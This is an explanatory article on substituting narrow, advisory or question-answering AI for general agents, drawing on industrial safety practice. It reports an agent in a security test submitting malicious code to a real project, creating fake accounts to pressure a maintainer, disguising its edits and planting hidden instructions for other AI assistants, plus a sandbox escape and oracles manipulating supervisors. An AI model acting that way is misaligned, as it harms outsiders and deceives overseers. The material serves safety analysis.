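# Replacing general AI agents with narrow or non-agentic AI as a safety measure

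## What substitution means in safety engineering and in AI

Substitution makes a dangerous activity safer by replacing a hazard with something less hazardous that meets the same need, rather than by adding safeguards to the original. For example, a printing firm practices substitution when it replaces solvent-based inks with plant-based ones, but not when it keeps the solvents and gives workers respirators.

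In AI safety, substitution applies mainly to general agents, which are AI systems that plan and act toward goals across many domains with little supervision. Some researchers want to replace these agents in many of their uses with systems that lack some of what makes agents dangerous. The candidates are software that advises while a person acts, systems that only answer questions, predictors with no goals, and models competent in a single domain. The reasoning comes from industrial safety, where the vocabulary is older and much more exact.

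### Hazard, risk and the order of controls

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of technical standards known as Guide 51, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Solvent is the same hazard in a drum in a locked store as in an open tray beside a press, but the risk from the open tray is much higher. An AI system's hazard is its built-in capacity to cause harm, before anyone adds safeguards. Its risk is how likely that capacity is to cause harm in actual use, and how bad the harm would be.

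Safety measures also have a standard ranking. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five levels in order of preference, and a print shop can illustrate all of them:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The firm stops printing and publishes online.
2. Substitution replaces the source with a safer alternative, and plant-based ink is NIOSH's own example.
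3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker, for instance with a barrier or a ventilation system over the press.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter the press room.
5. Personal protective equipment comes last: gloves, goggles, respirators.

NIOSH justifies the order by how much effort each level requires from people. The top three work without much human involvement, while rules and protective equipment require steady effort from workers and their supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects only workers who wear it correctly every day.

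Guide 51 reduces the ranking to three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Elimination and substitution both belong to the first step. The guide's rationale is broader than NIOSH's because it covers equipment failures as well as people not following safety rules. ISO/IEC argue that protection built into a product is likely to last, whereas experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. Ink with little solvent, for example, releases little vapour whether or not the fan is running.

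The ranking is a default with conditions. NIOSH tells employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones, including any that arise when the substitute combines with other things in the workplace. It also warns that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, though they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. This warning applies to AI because companies have already built their products and working habits around agents.

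Even more importantly, Guide 51 requires standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a careful designer would foresee that if the plant-based ink dries slowly, press operators may start thinning it with solvent, which would bring back the hazard.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, rely on Guide 51 for the most capable general-purpose systems because it concerns harm to people, whereas broader standards concern an organisation's objectives. They also note that most AI-specific risk standards predate such systems and were written for narrow ones. The analogy between safety engineering and AI is weakest on measurement. A chemist can measure the vapour that an ink gives off, but there is no agreed scale for the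 hazard of a general agent, so claims that one AI system is less hazardous than another rest on arguments about what the system lacks.

### What can come out of a general agent

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes general agents by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prohibit the most dangerous systems, argues that the risks are most acute when all three are high.

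Many useful machines have only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superb at one task and does nothing until a scientist submits a sequence. By Aguirre's figures, it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, the general language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A robotic lawn mower works for hours unsupervised, but it has one job and no great skill. A self-driving car is autonomous and considerably competent but still narrow. Aguirre expects systems with two of the properties to be more widely useful than systems with one, and riskier. He also notes that driving, though nominally a single task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably.

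The lesser systems can still do harm. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw and general agents to a pet tiger. A chainsaw injures people, but only where somebody carries it. He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate. Raising one very high tends to raise the others, and an extremely capable general system may be difficult to keep passive.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cut the same object along different lines. They describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree:

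- Affordances are the actions a system is able to take in the world.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, so that, all else being equal, the system favours one outcome over another.
- Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to reason from it.

Goal-directedness is the slippery item on the list, and Bengio and colleagues pin it down with examples. A chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities has none, but if its designers give one class double weight, it acquires a preference. A language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goal either. Developers usually give it one afterwards, by training it on instructions and human ratings. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and let a scaffold do the rest. (A scaffold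 is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out its outputs and feeds back the results.)

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to bring about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Removing any one pillar would therefore be enough to deal with most categories of that risk.

If this is right, substitution is much easier than it looks, because a substitute can keep most of what makes AI useful. But the claim rests on a conceptual argument, and no experiment supports it. The argument is most convincing when a pillar is removed entirely. A system with no affordances, for example, can do nothing, but it is also useless. Any useful system produces at least some output that people read and act on, so in practice "removing" a pillar means reducing it, and the argument does not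 establish how far it must be reduced. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by restricting both affordances and goal-directedness in their proposed substitute, a predictor they call Scientist AI. They argue that the redundancy is justified because agency comes in degrees.

The two lists overlap only partly. Aguirre's "autonomy" includes both the power to act and the goals that direct the action. Bengio and colleagues use "intelligence" to cover both breadth and depth of competence, so they treat a narrow model as one with restricted intelligence. Together, the lists give four things a designer could remove from a general agent: its power to act, its goals, its breadth and its competence.

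Proposed substitutes for general AI agents differ in which properties they remove. Tool AI has much less power to act, because it works out options and shows them to a person, who decides and acts. An oracle is limited more strictly, since its only output is answers to questions, though it may be very capable and general. A non-agentic predictor only estimates the probability that statements are true, so it lacks goals as well as the power to act. A narrow model lacks breadth but may keep all the other properties. Few people propose reducing competence overall, because customers pay for it.

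### Telling substitution from guarding

The difference between replacing a hazardous ink and installing a fan is obvious in a print shop, but the same distinction is often unclear in software because one model can be used in many different products. One workable test is to imagine that the safety measure has failed and ask what system remains. If a full general agent remains, the measure was a guard rather than a substitution.

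Putting a general agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is a clear case of guarding. The sandbox reduces exposure, but the agent keeps its goals, breadth and skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four failures of this guard. In each, evaluators told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so failures of this kind appear to be rare. When the guard did fail, however, the agent still had all its abilities and could use them outside the sandbox.

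A general chat model with its tools switched off is harder to classify. It cannot send email, run code or move money, so it has lost most of its affordances, but it keeps its breadth and whatever goals it acquired in training. Whether this counts as substitution depends on who can turn the tools back on. For a member of the public who can only type questions and read answers, the chat model is a less hazardous system than the agent. For the developer, or anyone who can call the model from their own program, it is an agent with a guard on, because a few lines of configuration restore the affordances. People commonly undo the substitution by putting a scaffold around a non-agentic model to turn it into an agent, which is called wrapping.

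A narrow model that acts alone, such as the self-driving car, passes the test even though it looks more like an agent than the chat model does. Without its speed limiter and remote supervisor, the car would be dangerous, but it still could not write phishing emails, because it never had that ability. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might operate narrow agents safely where limited capability makes loss of control sufficiently unlikely, but they think some risk remains, partly because several narrow systems could collude.

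Proponents of substitutes often recommend using a non-agentic predictor as a guardrail, a component that checks what an agent proposes to do and blocks it if the estimated harm is too high. This may be a good safeguard, but it does not replace the agent.

### Four kinds of harm

A claim that a substitute is "less hazardous" is incomplete without specifying the harm, because a substitute can greatly reduce one kind of harm without reducing another.

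The argument about pillars concerns unintended goal pursuit, in which a system pursues a goal nobody gave it or pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. Loss of control is the extreme case, and removing a system's goals or affordances directly affects that risk.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system's help. Removing the system's goals does much less to prevent misuse, because the person has their own goals and can act on them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could ask their non-agentic system to help design a biological weapon or tailor propaganda. Similarly, Aguirre would put an expert virology model under closer scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive. Removing the dangerous knowledge does more to reduce misuse, and this means limiting the system's breadth and competence.

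AI systems can also cause harm through simple error, without a hostile user or an unintended goal. A car misreads a lane marking, or a structure predictor gets a protein wrong and a laboratory loses a month. Autonomy makes a large difference to the outcome, because a person who has to act on the system's output has a chance to catch the mistake, whereas a self-driving car carries out a steering command before anyone checks it.

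The safety case for an adviser depends on a human who really decides whether to act on its suggestions. People who rely on a system for long enough may stop checking its output or lose the skill to check it. Replacing an agent with an adviser does not automatically prevent this, and could make it matter more, because the adviser's safety depends on that human judgement. If the human approves every suggestion unread, the adviser has in effect become an agent that acts more slowly.

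### A baseline: the July 2026 incident

Judging how much hazard a substitute removes requires some idea of how hazardous the original is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented an example of unintended goal pursuit in detail in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. Agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project.

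AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

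Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and its assigned goal was a harmless exercise. The trouble came from the combination that Bengio and colleagues describe: a persistent goal, an open internet connection, and enough general ability to both write an exploit and impersonate a helpful stranger. Without the connection, the same model with the same goal could not have reached the maintainer.

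AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. Because of these conditions, the incident is weak evidence about risk in everyday use but rather good evidence about hazard, defined as what a system can do before safeguards are applied.

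Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated personas, so it may have honestly mistaken real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up report of October, replayed the attack in a simulation to test whether clearer information would have stopped it. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary at the point just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was the real one.

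After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Left to continue its task, it attacked anyway, in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. Adding a section that said DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 samples in 25. In the terms of Guide 51 that section was information for the user, the lowest of the three steps, and the result fits the guide's low opinion of it. (Operators would more often put such a rule in the system's main instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, and the replay did not test whether it would work better there.)

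More than one model behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, three of them Claude models, did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

Those low figures are a serious point against substitution, because there is less to gain from replacing agents if developers can train them to behave that well. Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in the incident, made the attempt in 0.3% of runs. But the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. The figure for Astra is doubtful for a related reason, because in 89% of runs the model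 wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

### How much harm a substitute removes

Even a far less hazardous substitute may reduce total harm only modestly, because some users will not switch and others will turn the substitute back into an agent. A small sum makes this concrete:

Harm after substitution = s[(1 − w)·h_sub + w·h_wrapped] + (1 − s)·h_agent

Here s is the share of uses that switch from the agent to the substitute, and w is the share of substitutes that somebody later wraps. The average harm per use is h_agent for the original agent, h_sub for the substitute and h_wrapped for a wrapped substitute. With invented numbers, suppose h_agent is 10, h_sub is 1, h_wrapped is 8, s is 0.5 and w is 0.3.

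The average harm from a use that has switched is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1. Half of the uses have switched, so they contribute 1.55 to the total, and the uses that stayed with the agent contribute another 5. The total falls from 10 to 6.55, a drop of about a third, even though the substitute is 90% less hazardous than the agent.

Each part of the sum corresponds to a question that one can ask of any proposed substitute. Does it carry less hazard than the agent? That is the gap between h_agent and h_sub. Does it stay non-agentic once people use it? That is w. What does it cost those who adopt it? The cost largely determines s, since people tend not to switch to something much slower or weaker unless someone makes them. Changing one or two of the invented numbers at a time shows where the leverage lies:

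| Case | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No substitution | 10.00 |
| Half switch, 30% of substitutes wrapped | 6.55 |
| As above, but the unwrapped substitute is perfectly harmless | 6.20 |
| Half switch, none wrapped | 5.50 |
| 80% switch, 30% wrapped | 4.48 |
| All switch, 30% wrapped | 3.10 |
| All switch, none wrapped | 1.00 |

On these numbers, perfecting the substitute is worth 0.35, about the same as switching another 5% of uses to it. A research programme that makes a safe system slightly safer but slightly less attractive could easily leave everyone worse off. The ordering depends on the values, and the quality of the substitute would matter much more if adoption were nearly universal and there were little wrapping.

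The formula also assumes that the uses that switch are typical, and they may well not be. If cautious hospitals adopt the substitute and reckless traders keep their agents, the average harm among the remaining uses rises above 10 and the benefit shrinks. Averages work tolerably for plain error, since halving the number of faulty systems roughly halves the number of accidents, but they work badly for loss of control. If a single agent could do irreversible damage, halving the number of agents might only delay it.

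## Tool AI: systems that advise while people act

Tool AI changes a general agent less than any other substitute does, because a person takes over only the decision and the action. The best-known case for it comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute used the term to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

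The Singularity Institute hoped to give an AGI goals so well chosen that people could safely let it act. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought this was almost hopeless. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He proposed building AI that advises people and leaves them to act.

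### The argument from Google Maps

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool AI. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no incentive to trick the driver, because its behavior as a whole isn't designed to maximize any single quantity.

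Karnofsky then described an agent and a tool as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Programmers can choose either second step wherever the calculation is a distinct step, which Karnofsky thought was true of most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

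The argument needs four premises:

1. Calculation is separable from execution.
2. A system that only displays its results has no reason to deceive anyone.
3. A person can judge what the system displays.
4. The result is useful enough that people can do without the agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded that summer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that the danger reappears when somebody tries to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a program. He did not deny that a tool might turn out to be the best design.

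### Separating calculation from execution

In an earlier dialogue with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch doesn't specify how to do four things: understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find good plans without checking all of them, and explain the chosen plan.

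The search for plans is the biggest problem for separability. No program can check every possible action, even in a toy world. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improves on such human work would have to do original research, which includes writing and running its own programs. Much of its activity would then happen during the "calculate" step, before anyone sees a result.

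Karnofsky had foreseen one version of this objection, about gathering data. His tool would treat its data as fixed or make only a few pre-approved kinds of query, and if it needed more, it would explain why and ask. That works for an occasional request to run a survey, but much less well for thousands of small internal experiments, because nobody would read the requests. Karnofsky also allowed programmers to skip particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it lets a tool gradually become an agent through changes that are each made for a good reason.

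Language models have made the question easier in one respect, because their boundary with the outside world is clear. The model produces text, and a scaffold either displays the text or runs it. If a model writes a command to delete a file, nothing is deleted until another program executes the command. Karnofsky was wrong about the inside of such systems, since language models contain no table of actions and scores that a programmer could print out. But advice can still be separated from action where it matters most for safety, although wrapping the model in a scaffold that runs its output turns it back into an agent just as easily.

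### Whether a system that only displays can deceive

Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that his tool wants anything. Neither of its instructions is to maximise a quantity in the world, so he saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive.

Yudkowsky focused on the word "summarise". If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, so something has to decide what to leave out. The designers of a map can decide this in advance because they know that drivers need a line on a road. A tool that answers questions in any field has to work out what each reader needs, which probably requires predicting how readers will react. A program that chooses explanations by their predicted effect on readers could inform or manipulate them, depending on exactly which effect it scores highly.

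In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a tool AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that there is no cure and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and also meets the request, because the disease is gone at no cost.

Karnofsky's defenders had a good answer, which was that this failure occurs only if the program considers the effects of its own report when choosing what to report. One commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) wrote that a tool reports which plans would make the parameter high if somebody carried them out, rather than choosing its output to make the parameter high. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed printing the plan and answering questions about it with fixed procedures that maximise nothing. People would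 question the program, adjust it until its plans looked safe, and then carry them out by other means.

Yudkowsky replied that answering even a plain question about a plan's effects requires judging which effects matter. Suppose two plans would both get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't account for the value people place on music might omit that loss, and a program that tried to list every physical consequence would never finish.

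The two men were partly describing different failures. A report can leave out the music through ignorance alone, and Karnofsky's design does little to prevent that. Deception requires something that selects reports for their effect on readers, which his design excludes. Today's chat models often don't exclude such selection, because developers train them on human ratings, which reward answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

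Some recent evidence also supports Karnofsky. In the replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 usually gave sound answers about its attack, even though its actions were unsound. The same model used as an adviser would therefore have given a person a reason to stop. However, this was a single scenario, and the researchers knew which question to ask.

Another defence holds that Yudkowsky criticised only extremely powerful tools. One commenter on his reply described tool AI as ordinary decision support, such as a program that plans routes or decides where products go on shelves. The search algorithm behind such a program is standard and well understood, and people can test it in simulation until they trust it. This is a doubtful reading of Karnofsky, who wrote of "tool-AGI" throughout and told Tallinn that he did not mean something necessarily narrow. But the commenter is right about tool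 AI itself, because most of the work that people might take away from agents today, such as planning deliveries or drafting contracts, doesn't require superhuman strategy. For these uses, an omission that nobody notices is a more realistic worry than a persuasive but dangerous plan.

### A case: the cheapest way to end a disease

Suppose a health ministry asks a tool for the cheapest way to end a parasitic disease in a population of 10 million. Plan A uses a drug that costs $2 per person, or $20 million. It clears the parasite but kills one patient in 2,000, or 5,000 people. Plan B uses a safer drug that costs $9 per person, or $90 million. The tool ranks plan A first, and its summary includes the price and the end of the disease but omits the deaths.

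The first failure was in the scoring. Plan A saves $70 million but causes 5,000 more deaths, a saving of $14,000 per death, and a scoring function that gave deaths any reasonable weight would have ranked plan B first. The official asked for the "cheapest" plan, and the tool ranked the plans by price alone. An agent with the same scoring function would also have chosen plan A.

A tool differs from an agent in what happens next, because the summary and the reader each offer a chance to catch the mistake:

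| Where the fault lies | Outcome with a tool | Outcome with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring ignores deaths, but the summary reports them | The official rejects plan A | The agent carries out plan A |
| Scoring ignores deaths, and so does the summary | The official approves plan A, unless someone thinks to ask about side effects | The agent carries out plan A |
| The summary reports the deaths, but the official does not read that far | The official approves plan A | The agent carries out plan A |
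| The system failed to predict the deaths at all | The official approves plan A, but can halt it when patients start dying | The agent continues, unless its designers made it watch for deaths |

Making the system an agent would add no faults to the rows, but it would remove people's chances to notice the existing ones. The value of those chances depends on how often they work. If the summary includes a fatal side effect 90% of the time, and readers who could see it act on it 80% of the time, they stop 72% of such plans and let 28% through. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the summary omits side effects at random.

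Armstrong argued that it might not. He imagined a superintelligent tool whose designers had judged its summaries by whether people would later agree that they were good. A plan to kill everyone, summarised as a plan to cure everyone, could then score very well, because no one would be left to disagree or because the plan included altering people's minds until they agreed. In the ministry's case, a tool tuned for approval would tend to omit deaths from its summaries of the plans that cause them, since officials reject plans whose summaries mention deaths.

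Armstrong also considered a plan that consists of killing people one after another. An agent could start on it at once, while people following a tool's advice would stop after the first few victims. He concluded that a tool that takes such interruptions into account will favour plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late. A commenter noted that such a tool would also avoid suggesting some atrocities, because a plan that people would refuse is a poor plan by the tool's own measure. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily the tool can disguise a bad plan, which is much harder for a system of ordinary ability than Armstrong assumed. Armstrong himself judged a tool to be only slightly safer than a free agent.

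### How well people judge advice

Neither side of the 2012 debate tested the premise that a person can judge what the system displays. Psychologists have studied this question for decades in research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

Errors in a chat model's advice can worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage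 points. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically, and all were free to ignore the recommendations.

Experienced people are better at catching a tool's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. If the ministry's official caught errors at the same rate as the most experienced radiologists, the tool in the example would stop about 41% of fatal plans instead of 72%. The share might well be higher than 41%, because a fatal side effect stated in plain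 words is easier to spot than a misgraded scan.

Long use of an AI adviser may also weaken the skills people need to check its advice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced an AI detection system and some after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain part of the drop.

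*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Human review therefore adds most when the adviser is less accurate than the reviewer. This is the most awkward result for Karnofsky, who was relying on human review of an adviser far more intelligent than the reviewer.

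These experiments measured accuracy, which is not quite the same as safety. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a good adviser nine times and stops one catastrophe may be well worth having. But the reviewer has to recognise the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky had doubts about that too. The winning entry in a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to explain its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that the team had built good interfaces for understanding it.

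When people review only the advice they receive, they can miss harms that come from everyone's advice combined. A driver can decline a route from Google Maps, but no driver approves the overall effect of those routes on a city's traffic. Similarly, if a tool advised every schoolchild on a career, each family might find its own advice sound while the country trained far too many doctors.

### Designing better review

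A defender of tool AI can fairly object that most of these studies tested careless review, in which a suggestion appears on the screen and the person clicks. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs with 199 participants. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it than when the system simply showed its answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company competing for users might be tempted to remove those designs.

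The ministry's case suggests that the tool could also fill in a form with required entries for expected deaths and irreversible steps. An omission would then show up as a blank, and no one would need to guess which question to ask. This is close to Karnofsky's fixed procedure for printing a plan. It works best in fields where people already know what can go wrong, so it would not have saved the grandmother's music.

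Officials could also test a plan in stages. With a death rate of one in 2,000, the first 100,000 doses of plan A would kill about 50 people. Those deaths would be terrible, but they would be 1% of the full toll, and officials could discover the fault even if the tool had never predicted it. Of all the parts of Karnofsky's case, testing in stages also depends least on the reader's cleverness, because patients and doctors supply the feedback. However, it doesn't work for plans whose first step is irreversible.

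A third possibility is to have other AI systems check the advice. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagined people monitoring a modest system that monitors a stronger one. This would help if the systems made different mistakes, but two models with similar training might both overlook the deaths and reassure the official.

Better review can raise the share of bad plans that people catch, possibly by a lot. But each review measure takes time, and the pressure to drop these measures grows as the tool builds up a record of good advice.

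### How the 2012 forecasts fared

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) returned to the dispute in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The timing favored Karnofsky, because the leading chat models could discuss law, write programs and translate poetry, yet they acted only when someone typed a message, and they stopped once they had answered.

Yudkowsky, on the institute's side, had argued in an earlier essay that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". The essay is quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of this part of the argument. He was wrong on this important point, because language models acquired most of their breadth by learning to predict text, without any standing goal in the world. Karnofsky's claim that general competence does not require an agent has held up. His expectation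 that a tool would offer a transparent view of its reasoning has not, because nobody can directly see why a large neural network gives a particular answer.

Yudkowsky's argument about what people would choose to build was stronger. Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software runs as a tool, and Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software they interact with and forget the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car applies its stability control without a pop-up message, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Designers have software consult a human only when the advice is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom West's post also quotes, likewise predicted that AI systems that only compute and advise will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act.

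By 2026 that forecast looked right, at least about value. Developers had given the general chat models tools and long tasks, and the systems that AISI tested in July were agents of the kind Karnofsky had hoped people could do without. In 2012 a commenter had proposed a simpler test: whether, within ten years, drones would be carrying out missions without a pilot that required one at the time. If drones were killing people on their own, the commenter wrote, people would turn tool AIs into agents as well. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

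Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway. He imagined a programmer who defied conventional wisdom about safety and released one to gain power, and he thought the right response was security measures to stop such people. He did not foresee that agents would be built to meet ordinary commercial demand. Companies wanted software that finished a job without asking them to approve every step, and by 2026 several developers were selling it.

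## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

An oracle does even less than a tool AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because people act on its answers.

### How an oracle differs from a tool

A user might not notice any difference between an oracle and Karnofsky's tool, since both reply to typed questions. But Karnofsky meant his tool to have no goal at all, while an oracle may have one, such as answering accurately. The oracle's designers rely on it being able to pursue that goal only through its answers.

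Nick Bostrom thought an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering, according to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to part of the tenth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A pocket calculator is a harmless oracle of the first kind, superhuman at arithmetic and nothing else.

Using the second kind of oracle, a rational agent that can only answer questions, is closer to guarding a general agent than to replacing one. If the restriction on its output fails, it becomes a general agent with a new way to act, whereas a calculator could still only calculate. Bostrom also thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI.

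Oracles are attractive because they may be useful even if their goals differ from their owners'. For example, if someone asks for a mathematical proof and a computer can check every step, the oracle's motives hardly matter. Forecasts are much harder to check, because people usually have to act on them before the outcome is known.

### What can go wrong with an answer

An oracle with a goal could manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways it might persuade people to give it more control. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another a supervisor meant to keep it confined. The "oracles" persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often. These were role-playing games between people, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that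 limiting a persuasive speaker to text does not do much to confine them.

An oracle whose only goal is accuracy still has a reason to influence people, because some futures are easier to predict than others. It could improve its score by steering the world toward a more predictable future. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme example that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

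People could misuse even a perfectly honest oracle. Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its owner great power and would offer limited protection against foolish use. For example, a speculator who has bet against a bank could ask which rumour would ruin it, and a truthful answer would be harmful.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast p, the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. If p is at most 0.5, depositors stay fairly calm and the run has probability 0.10. If p is above 0.5, many rush to withdraw their money and the run has probability 0.98.

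The newspaper scores the oracle by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. After a forecast of 0.98, for instance, a run costs the oracle 0.02 nats and a quiet month costs it 3.91. Averaging over the two outcomes gives the expected loss for any forecast:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected log loss (nats) |
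|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.519 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

Two of these forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after publication. The expected losses at those two points are:

- At 0.10: −(0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.90 ln 0.90) = 0.325
- At 0.98: −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) = 0.098

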